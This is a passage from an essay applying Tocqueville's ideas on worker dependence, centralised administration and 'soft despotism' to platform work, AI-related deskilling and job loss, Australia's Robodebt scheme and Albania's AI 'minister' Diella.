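The chapter on wages gives an even better reason for doubt. Tocqueville says most French farm labourers owned a little land, just enough to live on, so they could go home and wait for a better offer if a farmer offered too little. Factory workers had no land and couldn't wait. Both groups lived in the same society and heard the same talk of equality, so property explains why only the farm labourers could refuse a bad wage, and belief in equality doesn't.

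Williams reaches a similar conclusion in *Tocqueville on Economic Inequality and the "Absenteeism of the Heart"*, drawing on Tocqueville's 1837 *Second Memoir on Pauperism*. In the memoir, Tocqueville describes how English farm workers lost their independence along with their access to land, and came to live at the mercy of wealthy neighbours. Factory workers also owned nothing and could lose their living in a trade crisis they couldn't foresee, and none of this required anyone to believe in equality.

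Halikias also relies on a passage about masters who are timid and harsh and servants who "consent to serve, and they blush to obey". But Tocqueville is describing a period of upheaval, when people have stopped believing in the old ranks but are not yet used to equality. "Such a condition is not democracy, but revolution," he concludes. Once equality is settled, he expects master and servant to keep to their contract without contempt or anger, and he had heard that white servants in New England did so. Halikias accepts that the ill feeling might fade where people can expect to rise, but replies that factory workers had little chance of rising. That is true, but this reply again attributes the trouble to their lack of prospects.

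A more modest version of his thesis still holds despite these objections. Belief in equality can make workers' dependence on employers harder to see and give employers an excuse to feel no responsibility for it, even if the belief does not create that dependence.

### Management by algorithm

Companies that find work for people online usually treat them as independent contractors, free to accept or refuse each job. This is about as close as modern work comes to Tocqueville's free contract. In *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (2019), Wood, Graham and colleagues studied people who do such work remotely for clients in other countries. They interviewed 107 workers in six countries in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and surveyed 656.

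These workers had no supervisor. Clients rated the finished work, and the platform's algorithm used the ratings to help decide which workers to show to the next client. Workers generally had a lot of freedom in how they did their jobs, which were often varied and complex. But the same system could also leave them with low pay, little social contact, irregular hours and exhaustion. The study didn't compare them with similar workers under human managers, so it can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of competing with people all over the world.

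The work hadn't narrowed these people's minds as pin-making was supposed to, but they were still dependent. A designer who can drop any client, provided she finds others, depends on clients in general, which fits Halikias's account well. She also depends on the company that runs her platform, because she usually can't take her ratings elsewhere. This dependence is personal, though it looks impersonal, because somebody at the company chose how the algorithm ranks her and could change it at any time.

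### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The pin-maker lost his general ability because he never used it, and AI could have a similar effect on people with more interesting jobs. Skill at work is also easier to measure than the ability to make personal decisions without asking an AI assistant.

The best-known evidence comes from doctors who examine the bowel for growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The share of patients in whom they found at least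 one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out seasonal variation or other changes in the mix of patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, although these were rare.

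A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, differences small enough to be due to chance. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no better or worse than at the start. Three of these seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result for this group is less certain.

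The two studies may not conflict. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have looked less carefully without it because they knew it would be back. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. On present evidence, the fear that experienced doctors quickly lose their skills looks less justified than it did in 2025.

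People who are still learning may have more to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment for Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used before. Half were allowed to use an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

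The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had made more mistakes and probably learned from fixing them themselves.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a good deal. Four people who had it write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Another four kept asking it to check or repair their work, and they were slow and scored only 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors scored 65%, about the same as people without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who learn well anyway may have been the ones who asked better questions.

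Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as possible and tested them straight away, so the experiment can't show what happens over a career. In one of their trial runs, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next, after a stricter warning.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that the researchers associate with AI doing the work went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the teams for two elite contests. The researchers suspect that the contests, which ban AI, select people who use it to practise more effectively and exclude those who use it instead of practising. This is a correlation, and people who were losing interest may have both practised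 less and relied more on AI.

Nobody yet knows whether such losses are happening across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to find out because companies' records show how people use the skills they already have, but not whether newcomers are acquiring them, and experiments can measure learning only in small groups. A firm could therefore look more productive every year while its new staff learned less and less.

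### Supervising the work or losing it

The comparison with the pin-maker has an important limit, because the factory narrowed each worker's task, while AI can take over the narrow task itself. The worker must then either supervise or find another job. A supervisor is in some ways closer to Tocqueville's employer than to his pin-maker, because she has to keep the whole piece of work in view.

Many programmers already work like this. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI lets developers do, describes people who hand well-defined jobs to AI agents and run several at once, sometimes while in meetings. Some write tests and standards for the agents to meet, though this was a small theme, at 2.7%. Others now fix bugs without asking anyone, which saves time but removes one of the small services that Tocqueville thought tied people together.

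Supervising AI takes more knowledge than it might seem to. The programmers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) spent much of the time AI saved them checking its work and deciding what to check. Two of them typed hardly any code but were as fast as colleagues who wrote all of theirs, because their team's instructions made the agent use structures they already knew. But AI had basically written the code that one newcomer submitted in the first month, and when colleagues reviewed it, the newcomer said, "I couldn't answer why the code was structured that way."

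Some evidence also suggests that AI is removing jobs, mainly for beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The losses were concentrated where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no measurable effect on pay or hours. Both studies rely on data from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show the effects of more capable agents since then.

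This evidence suggests that AI is turning some experienced workers into supervisors while making it harder for young people to get the jobs in which they would learn to supervise. An experienced programmer can judge an agent's code because she spent years writing her own. If firms stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of people like her, unless AI becomes good enough not to need checking.

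In that case workers would have less bargaining power than the pin-maker had. His employer could replace him easily but couldn't make pins without workers, so a strike cost the employer money even if he could afford to wait. An employer whose software can do the whole job has much less reason to settle.

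## Centralised administration and automated government

Tocqueville expected industry to strengthen the state as well as employers. Factories bring together crowds of workers who need protection and have to be kept in order, and he thought governments would do both. This is one of several reasons he gives for expecting democratic countries to centralise power. He thought whether centralisation was harmful depended on which powers were centralised.

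### Two kinds of centralisation

Governmental centralisation means concentrating the power to decide matters common to the whole nation, such as general laws and foreign relations, as when a parliament sets one tariff for every port. Administrative centralisation means concentrating the power to manage local and particular affairs, as when a ministry in the capital decides whether a village may repair its bridge.

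A country can centralise its government without centralising its administration. In 1.1.5 Tocqueville describes England as having a strong national government that left local affairs alone, whereas France had centralised both. In New England, the state required every town to have a school, but the town built it, paid for it and ran it. The town's collector also gathered the state's taxes, whereas in France a state collector gathered even the village's taxes.

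Tocqueville thought no nation could prosper without governmental centralisation, because without it a nation could never use its whole strength. His example is the old German Empire, whose parts seldom acted together. But he thought administrative centralisation weakened people by leaving them nothing to run. He describes Europeans who think the state of their own street and church is the business of a powerful stranger called the government. They give way to any clerk but defy the law as soon as nobody is there to enforce it.

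Tocqueville admits that a central administration would have kept better accounts and tidier villages than American towns did, but he admires local administration for its effect on the citizens.

Tocqueville also objected on practical grounds that a central power, however enlightened, can't take in all the details of a great people's life, because the work exceeds human strength. This was a good argument when clerks kept records by hand, but it is much weaker now that governments have computers. They don't affect his argument that citizens lose the habit of running things, since it applies however well the central power does the work.

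### Why equal citizens centralise

Tocqueville argues in 2.4.2 that people who differ little from their neighbours can't see why a rule that applies to one person shouldn't apply to everyone, so they regard uniform law as the first condition of good government. They dislike the special rights of cities and great families, which once stood between a king and his subjects. Uniformity also suits the government, because it spares officials from inquiring into countless details.

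In 2.4.3 Tocqueville adds resentment to the reasons democratic peoples centralise power. He argues that a man in a democracy hates to obey his neighbour, because he mistrusts his neighbour's justice and envies his power. He finds it less humiliating to obey the state, which stands far above everyone, and giving power to the state also keeps it from his neighbour.

Americans today don't fit this description very well, since Gallup's polls have found for decades that they trust local government more than the federal government. Tocqueville anticipated this objection, writing that democratic nations often hate the people who hold central power but "always love that power itself". This makes his claim hard to test, though people who despise Washington do still ask it for money and new laws.

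Individualism has the same effect. Citizens too busy with their own affairs for public business leave it to the state, the only visible and permanent representative of their common interests. They also give the state more power if it promises to keep order.

Tocqueville argues in 2.4.5 that factory workers need more regulation than other people because they face sudden swings between plenty and want, and their work may ruin their health. Industry also needs roads, canals and harbours, which individuals in an equal society are too poor to build, so governments build them and people come to depend on government a little more. Britain's Factory Act of 1833, which barred children under nine from most textile mills and created inspectors to enforce the rule, fits his point about regulation, though few people would now call it a step towards servitude. Britain was also still an aristocratic country,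 which suggests that factories lead to government inspection whether or not conditions are equal.

Tocqueville mentions other causes that vary from country to country. War favours whoever can direct all of a nation's resources to one place. Revolution removes the class that used to manage local affairs, which is why he thought Napoleon deserved neither praise nor blame for centralising France. The Americans avoided this, partly because they had governed themselves before they became equal.

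Tocqueville also noticed that governments were getting better at administration. They did more, faster and at less expense, and had found ways of inspecting their own officials "with less trouble". He was writing about improved paperwork, but people make much the same case for computerising an office.

### What stopped earlier rulers

Tocqueville writes in 2.4.6 that no earlier sovereign ever tried to direct each of his subjects personally. Lack of information, an imperfect administrative system and, above all, unequal conditions would soon have stopped anyone who had thought of it. He says the tyranny of the Roman emperors "was violent, but its range was limited". They could take any man's property or life, but most of their provinces had separate administrations and busy municipalities, and the details of private life lay largely beyond the emperors' control.

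Computing has largely removed the lack of information that once limited central governments. American Affairs' *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy* draws on James Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how little a premodern state knew about its subjects' wealth, land or even identity. Medieval rulers therefore had to tax indirectly. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) explains that these rulers set quotas for whole towns and villages and left the local nobility to administer them. A modern tax office can learn each person's wages from their employer. AI lets governments also use material that no clerk would have had time to read, such as millions of letters or recorded phone calls, though it can't supply information that nobody has recorded.

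Administration is also becoming less of an obstacle. Ordinary software made it easy to apply a fixed rule to millions of people, and AI may make it easy to read a file and draft a decision that used to need an official's judgement. Officials also limited rulers because a ruler needed thousands of them, and they could delay, make exceptions or refuse. A ruler needs far fewer people's cooperation if software does their work.

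Inequality of conditions obstructed rulers in two ways. First, it gave some subjects the strength to resist. By Tocqueville's account, the decline of the nobility had removed that obstacle long before computers existed. Courts, unions and local councils now provide some of the same resistance, and AI doesn't abolish them. Second, inequality meant that people lived under so many different customs and privileges that no single rule could fit them all. AI may make a difference here, because a government that can easily adapt its orders to each person no longer needs people to be alike. Tocqueville thought governments favoured uniformity mainly because it saved them trouble. A central power that treated everyone differently might interfere with private life more closely than the one he imagined, although citizens who resent privileges would probably object.

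### Robodebt: one sum, 433,000 people

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a computer to repeat a simple calculation on a very large scale, without any AI. Centrelink, the national welfare agency, pays benefits fortnightly, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared these reports with the tax office's records of annual income. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't supply better evidence, the government could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

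Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights, she truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit. The system averages her annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on the benefit, and the system calculates a debt. The method works for people with steady incomes, but many people on benefits have irregular ones.

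Before the scheme, officers looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for pay records. Once the process went online in 2016, it produced up to 20,000 notices a week. Recipients now had to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier.

Ministers and senior officials chose the averaging rule and kept it, although people called the scheme a robot. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year did not mention the problem.

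Robodebt centralised welfare administration internally, though it took no power from towns or states, because welfare payments were already a national matter. Before the scheme, an officer who saw that a student had worked only in the summer could act on it. Robodebt replaced much of that judgement with one rule for the whole country. Tocqueville's definition of administrative centralisation doesn't quite cover this, since he was thinking of power moving from a village to a capital. But the effect on the welfare recipient was similar, because she no longer dealt with anyone who both knew her circumstances and could decide her case.

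People could formally contest a debt by entering their payslips online, asking for a review or going to a tribunal. In 2017, some tribunal members ruled that income averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings in the tribunal's higher division, which published its decisions. It carried on averaging, so the rulings helped only the people who had won them.

Many recipients assumed they had made a mistake. Volunteers set up a website, #NotMyDebt, to collect their stories. It worked much as Tocqueville thought a newspaper should, by showing scattered people that they had the same problem. Legal aid lawyers then took up the case of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. It abandoned the scheme the next year.

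In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action over Robodebt. He found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after learning of their debts.

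American Affairs argues that automated decisions threaten political legitimacy because even the people who write an algorithm often can't explain its results. Some AI systems do have this problem, but the Australian system used simple arithmetic that was easy to check. Recipients were harmed because they had to prove their innocence, and because officials ignored the people who told them they were wrong. A more sophisticated system used in the same way could do the same harm.

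### Diella: a minister without a ministry

Albania's Diella had a grander title than any Australian computer system but far less effect. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed it to his cabinet as a member "created virtually", according to CP24's *Albania’s prime minister appoints an AI-generated ‘minister’ to tackle corruption* (2025). Channels TV's *Experts Question Albania’s AI-Generated Minister* quotes his promise that public tenders would be "100 percent free of corruption".

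Having a chatbot handle public tenders has some appeal in a country where several former ministers are in prison or on trial, because a chatbot has no relatives to favour. But people still have to write the criteria for a tender, choose the data and maintain the system, and criminals can bribe or threaten them instead.

This soon became more than a theoretical worry. In December 2025 prosecutors put the director of the National Agency for the Information Society, which had built Diella, under house arrest along with her deputy. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* reports that prosecutors were investigating 12 tenders, mostly for maintaining servers. Courts imposed measures on eight people in all, and Tirana Times reports that prosecutors suspect the two officials of belonging to a group that systematically manipulated the agency's contracts. Police arrested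 one of the group's alleged leaders on 26 August 2026, according to the same newspaper's *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). These are accusations, and they concern the agency's contracts, not anything Diella did.

Diella seems to have had little chance to act. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still reported only that Rama said Diella would eventually work on tenders. Rama nevertheless told the United Nations General Assembly in September that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

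The decisions legally remained Rama's. Tirana Times reported that the president's decree made him directly responsible for Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out parts of two decrees, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution.

The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints its reasoning. The judges held that a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that using AI doesn't change who is responsible for them. They found that they had no jurisdiction over the complaint because the wording affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, the members of parliament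 weren't a party to any conflict of powers, and Diella wasn't an official whose appointment the court could examine. The decrees had created no new ministry, according to the headline of Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026).

So the plan for Diella would centralise power, although Diella itself hasn't done so. If Rama's office controlled a system that scored every tender, the office would gain influence over choices that officials across the government now make, whatever the constitution said about who was responsible. A losing bidder would need to know how the system had scored the bids and which official to hold to account. The court's principle helps with the second need, because it means that some official must be accountable.

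Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, has the most concrete complaint so far. Shehu (2026) reported in February, in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that she is suing the government and says she never agreed to play a minister.

### Can AI make central planning work?

The Australian and Albanian cases don't show what a competent government with good AI could direct from the centre, because Australia's computers applied a bad rule and Albania's minister hasn't yet applied any. Economists have argued about a version of this question for a century. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that socialist planners couldn't calculate rationally without market prices. The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought planners could find suitable prices by trial and error, and in the 1960s he wrote that a computer would solve the equations in less than a second.

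Mökander and Schroeder make a modern case that central direction is feasible. They imagine a state that uses AI to run its tax system and to keep adjusting it, learning from the results, to reduce economic inequality. They have reservations, though, because the system would shut out other political values and override people's own sense of what they owe each other. One democratic advantage is that the government would have to state its aim exactly, so the public could argue about it.

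Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that planners lack the knowledge to put into the equations. Much of it is short-lived facts about particular places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Nobody knows all these facts, but prices let people use them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. Some knowledge is tacit: people can use it but can't put it into words. A mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. The Cosmos Institute takes Hayek's side in an essay subtitled "Why even superintelligence needs a price".

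AI weakens the point about tacit knowledge, because a system that learns from recordings of failing engines doesn't need the mechanic to explain anything. But it does need the recordings, and much local knowledge disappears before anyone records it. People also have reasons to mislead a planner. A factory manager who wants to be safe will ask for more steel than he needs, whereas he would have to pay for the extra if steel had a price. And if companies and households have AI too, they will change their plans faster, which will make the economy harder for the planner to predict.

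Hayek's argument is therefore still strong against planning a whole economy, but much weaker against the kind of administration that worried Tocqueville. The facts that Robodebt lacked were on people's payslips, so they weren't tacit. From 2018, Australian employers began reporting wages to the tax office every payday, which gives the government far better figures than an annual total divided by 26. Better information prevents that injustice, but it also lets the state see more of everyone's life.

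Hayek showed why central direction tends to be wasteful, but governments still attempt it. Tocqueville's guardian state wouldn't have to set prices. It would only have to manage enough small affairs that people stopped managing them themselves, and it would be more dangerous in that respect if it worked well.

### When local power is the oppressor

Local self-government has often left local people free to oppress their neighbours. American slavery rested on the laws of individual states, and after abolition Southern states and towns built a system of segregation that lasted until the 1960s. Anyone who praises American local liberty has to explain why Black Southerners often looked to Washington for help.

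Voting is the clearest case, because a uniform rule from the capital gave hundreds of thousands of people a share in self-government that local discretion had denied them. Before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, a county registrar in Mississippi could ask an applicant to interpret a section of the state constitution, and then decide for himself whether the answer was good enough. In 1965 about 7% of the state's eligible Black residents were registered to vote. The Act suspended such tests and allowed the federal government to send examiners to register voters, and by 1967 about 60% were registered.

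Tocqueville observed in 2.4.4 that people fighting an aristocracy try to centralise administration to take local affairs out of its hands, and that the lower classes in England were doing so at the time. In 2.3.1 he wrote that a man full of humanity towards his equals becomes insensitive to the suffering of others "from the moment when equality ceases", and gave the American slaveholder as his example. But he didn't put the two observations together and conclude that enslaved people, or their descendants, might need a strong central power more than anyone.

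Tocqueville's distinction between the two kinds of centralisation offers part of an answer. The right to vote concerns the whole nation, so he could support a national law about it and still want counties to keep the register. That wasn't enough in Mississippi, because the county officials were breaking the rule. The examiners took over a local task, which was plainly administrative centralisation, and it was justified. But the history gives no reason to trust either level of government by itself. A defender of local power can fairly add that central power had once served the slaveholders, since the federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required the return of people who had escaped, and several Northern states passed laws to obstruct it.

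The philosophers Sparks and Jayaram extend the case for uniform rules to software. In *Rule by Automation* (2022), which Mökander and Schroeder discuss, they argue that automating the work of front-line officials makes people freer and more equal, because people no longer depend on someone else's arbitrary will. The case of the Mississippi registrar is good evidence for this view. Mökander and Schroeder also cite research in Sweden and the United States which found that people trust institutions more where the rules are clear and officials apply them consistently. This finding counts against the idea that central administration always weakens the tie between citizens and their government.

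Applying a rule consistently is only fair if the rule itself is fair. Mökander and Schroeder mention SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that discriminated against minorities and breached the right to privacy. An unfair program can harm everyone it covers across a country on the same day, whereas an unfair official harms only the people in his district. But the victims of a national program also have only one rule to challenge. Before 1965 the US Justice Department had to fight over voting rights one county at a time, whereas the Australian government's concession in Deanna Amato's case undermined debts calculated by averaging income throughout the country.

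## Soft despotism: the definition and the argument for it

Tocqueville's greatest fear was of a central power that gave people little to complain about. In volume 2, part 4, chapter 6 of *Democracy in America*, he imagines a government that looks after people so thoroughly that they forget how to manage anything themselves. Australia's Robodebt scheme differed because it wronged its victims, and some of them fought it once they found each other.

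Tocqueville couldn't find a name for the oppression he feared. He thought "despotism" and "tyranny" described something older and harsher, so he described it as "an immense and tutelary power", a guardian standing over a crowd of equal people who hardly notice each other. Later scholars called it "soft despotism". The Intercollegiate Studies Institute's *Tocqueville Said This Would Happen* points out that Tocqueville never used that phrase. The term requires both a power that looks after people and a population whose members are isolated from each other and no longer run their own towns.

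### From Caesars to clerks

In 1835 Tocqueville had warned of a more violent despotism. He thought a people who failed to give every citizen a share in government might end up ruled by one man, as the Romans were under the Caesars. He also worried that an elected assembly could be tyrannical, as the Convention that governed France during the Revolution had been.

Schleifer traces the change through Tocqueville's drafts. Around the end of 1836, Tocqueville's friend Louis de Kergolay wrote from Germany that he trembled to see armies governing Europe in the name of equality, with the discipline of a regiment, a classroom or a prison. For a while Tocqueville expected soldiers and clerks to rule together. By 1840 his account of despotism still included this discipline but left out most of the soldiers.

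On 7 March 1838 Tocqueville called his earlier picture of despotism "declamatory, common, hackneyed and false". He no longer believed that an orderly, peaceful society could produce anything like the colossal, barbaric tyranny of Rome. The people of such a society would be "asleep rather than chained in the arms of clerks and soldiers".

A month later he noted a more tactical reason. He wrote that warnings about the Caesars frightened nobody, though he thought the fear was not so unreasonable, and that he ought to aim at the truth that was "the most easily grasped and the most useful". So he chose the tutelary power partly because it would worry readers who dealt with officials every day. The tutelary power is more useful as an extreme case for comparison with real governments than as a forecast that any country would match in full.

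### Six features

Tocqueville calls this power "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", and adds that it tries to keep people in "perpetual childhood". If a swing in a village playground is about to break, a provident power foresees the need and sends an inspector, who finds the worn chain before any parent does. The power is minute because a department in the capital concerns itself with one swing, and regular because the inspector comes every March and fits whatever model the rules prescribe. The *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century French reference work, had defined despotism as the rule of one man by caprice. Tocqueville copied that definition into his notes, but the guardian he describes does not act by caprice.

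"Absolute" is the hardest word to reconcile with the rest of the definition, because Tocqueville goes on to say that the people may elect this power. He seems to mean that it has no rivals in everyday affairs, since it aims to be "the sole agent and the only arbiter" of people's happiness. If the parents would rather have a climbing frame, no parish council or playground committee has the authority to buy one.

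Soft despotism is mild because it seldom forces anyone to do anything. Tocqueville writes that such a power "does not destroy, it prevents birth". A father who starts building a climbing frame himself won't go to prison, but he will probably give up when he learns that he needs a certificate, an insurance policy and a form that the office is still revising.

Tocqueville expected this mildness because he thought that equality made people gentler and that rulers in a society without great fortunes would have moderate desires like everyone else. He allowed for cruelty only in crises, which would be "rare and brief". The twentieth century is strong evidence against him, since Hitler and Stalin both ruled countries that had already abolished the nobility's legal privileges. One could reply that war and revolution had brought them to power, but those crises were neither rare nor brief. Equality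 therefore doesn't guarantee the mildness that is part of the definition of soft despotism.

A parent also watches, provides and decides, but hopes that the child will one day manage alone. The department will replace the swing as long as the village exists, and the villagers will never learn to do it. Tocqueville didn't object to every guardian. In a draft that Schleifer quotes, he could imagine the French state acting as guardian to the communes, the smallest units of local government, to emancipate them. The state might treat the communes like children but not like fools, because "Only fools are kept under supervision throughout their lives."

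### Dictators, seat belts and nudges

Soft despotism differs from dictatorship because it depends on how much of daily life the rulers manage, rather than on who rules. A dictator may leave chess clubs and churches alone if they stay out of politics, and an elected government may manage every playground. Tocqueville noted in May 1838 that the administration would weigh on people just as heavily under a king, an assembly or even anarchy.

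Totalitarian rulers want far more from people than a tutelary power does. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used terror and also demanded that people show enthusiasm by joining youth leagues and parades. A tutelary power is content if people stay at home and enjoy themselves. "Only novice despots are enemies of joy", Tocqueville wrote in a draft. In another, he called some petty princes of southern Europe clumsy for harassing harmless subjects, since people in his day would sooner lose their rights than their comforts.

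Ordinary paternalism means overriding someone's choice for his own good, as a seat-belt law does. Such a law settles one decision and leaves the driver to run the rest of his life. It would contribute to soft despotism only if the same authority made so many such decisions for people that they lost the habit of deciding for themselves.

Nudging is harder to distinguish from soft despotism. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used the word in *Nudge* (2008) for arranging choices so that people tend to choose well while remaining free to choose otherwise. An employer might enrol all its staff in a pension scheme unless they object. Like Tocqueville's tutelary power, a nudge guides the will without breaking it, and it works best on people who aren't thinking about the choice. But anyone can leave the scheme by signing a form. A single nudge is therefore harmless by Tocqueville's standard, though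 a thousand from one office might not be, particularly if people had stopped considering whether to opt out.

### Elections and small affairs

Tocqueville thought a government could be despotic even if voters could dismiss it. He believed his contemporaries wanted both to be led and to remain free, and that electing a guardian let them feel they had both. In his account, they leave their dependence briefly to choose a master and then return to it.

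Tocqueville concedes that an elected guardian is "infinitely preferable" to one who answers to nobody, and that obedience is less degrading when a man can imagine he is obeying himself. In the margin of his manuscript, he even wondered whether this was the best that equality could be expected to offer.

But people cannot keep up an ability that they use only to vote every few years. Tocqueville also found it hard to see how people who had given up directing themselves could choose their leaders well. In his drafts, he added that a minister who spends half the year defending himself in parliament has no time to run the affairs of every province, so an unelected clerk decides them.

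In another draft, Tocqueville imagines being a secret friend of absolute power who has to grant his country some freedom. He would give it one national assembly and let the deputies debate war, peace and the budget. But he would stop the inhabitants of any canton from settling things among themselves, to "prevent liberty from becoming established in habits".

Tocqueville writes in 2.4.6 that he would think freedom "less necessary in great things than in little ones", if people could be sure of having one without the other. A great command, such as an order to join the army, comes rarely and affects a limited number of people, who can plainly see that they are obeying. Small commands reach everyone every day. None of them is worth a fight, so people get used to giving way and eventually stop consulting their own wishes.

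This claim is wrong as a ranking of what matters. A young man would rather need a permit for his shed than die in a war he had no say in. It is more convincing as a claim about how people learn, because they can practise judgement only on things that come up often and have results they can see. Playgrounds, unlike treaties, meet that description. But the claim applies only to some small affairs. Residents lose nothing by leaving the town's water tests to a laboratory, since they never set the chlorine level together and would have learned little from trying.

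### The argument in six premises

Tocqueville spread his argument over several chapters. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Equality of conditions makes people independent of each other, which leaves them isolated and individually weak.
2. Equal people want comfort and spend most of their energy on getting and keeping it.
3. People who are isolated, weak and busy hand their common affairs, and then some of their private ones, to a central power.
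4. The more that power does, the less practice people get in deciding and acting together.
5. Without practice they lose the ability to govern themselves, and eventually the wish to.
6. People who have lost both can't choose or control their rulers well, even if they keep the vote.

The evidence on isolation is mixed. The Americans Tocqueville met were equal without being isolated, though the British broadband study suggests people can drop out of civic organisations while keeping their friends.

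Tocqueville wrote in a note that the taste for well-being leads people towards servitude in two ways, by distracting them from public affairs and by making them depend on whoever controls the sources of well-being. But the same taste can just as easily bring people together, as it did in trade unions and consumer cooperatives. It also limits the guardian government, because people who put comfort first will turn on a government that stops providing it.

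Tocqueville's best example of delegation is the savings bank. Charitable people had set up these banks to help the poor save, and he reports in 2.4.5 that in almost every country the banks were merging with the state. He saw the state taking over charity and schooling too, and governments now do far more of both than they did in 1840. Isolation explains only part of this. Private charity had left many children hungry and untaught, and people often organised to get the state to act. British trade unions, whose members were very good at acting together, helped to found the Labour Party, which created the National Health Service in 1948.

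The premise about practice holds where the state takes over something people used to run together, unless they spend the time this frees on other shared work, such as serving on the school board.

The argument then depends on whether people really lose the ability to govern themselves. Formerly communist countries offer some evidence that they do. Using surveys from the mid-1990s, the political scientist Marc Morjé Howard found that people there belonged to about 0.9 kinds of organisation on average, compared with about 2.4 in older democracies. But Howard thinks this is largely because the communist state had made people join so many organisations that they came to distrust them. And in 1980, after 35 years of communist rule, Polish workers founded the trade union Solidarity, which had around ten million members within about a year. A defender of Tocqueville could point out that the Catholic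 Church had stayed independent in Poland and gave people somewhere to meet. Communist governments were also harsh, so they test a claim about mild ones only indirectly. Still, Solidarity suggests that people can quickly recover the ability to act together if they have a strong enough reason.

An essay from the University of Notre Dame Press on Tocqueville's writings about poverty finds some hope of recovery in his account of the habits people form in local politics and associations. But it expresses doubt that agencies would willingly give up powers they had acquired.

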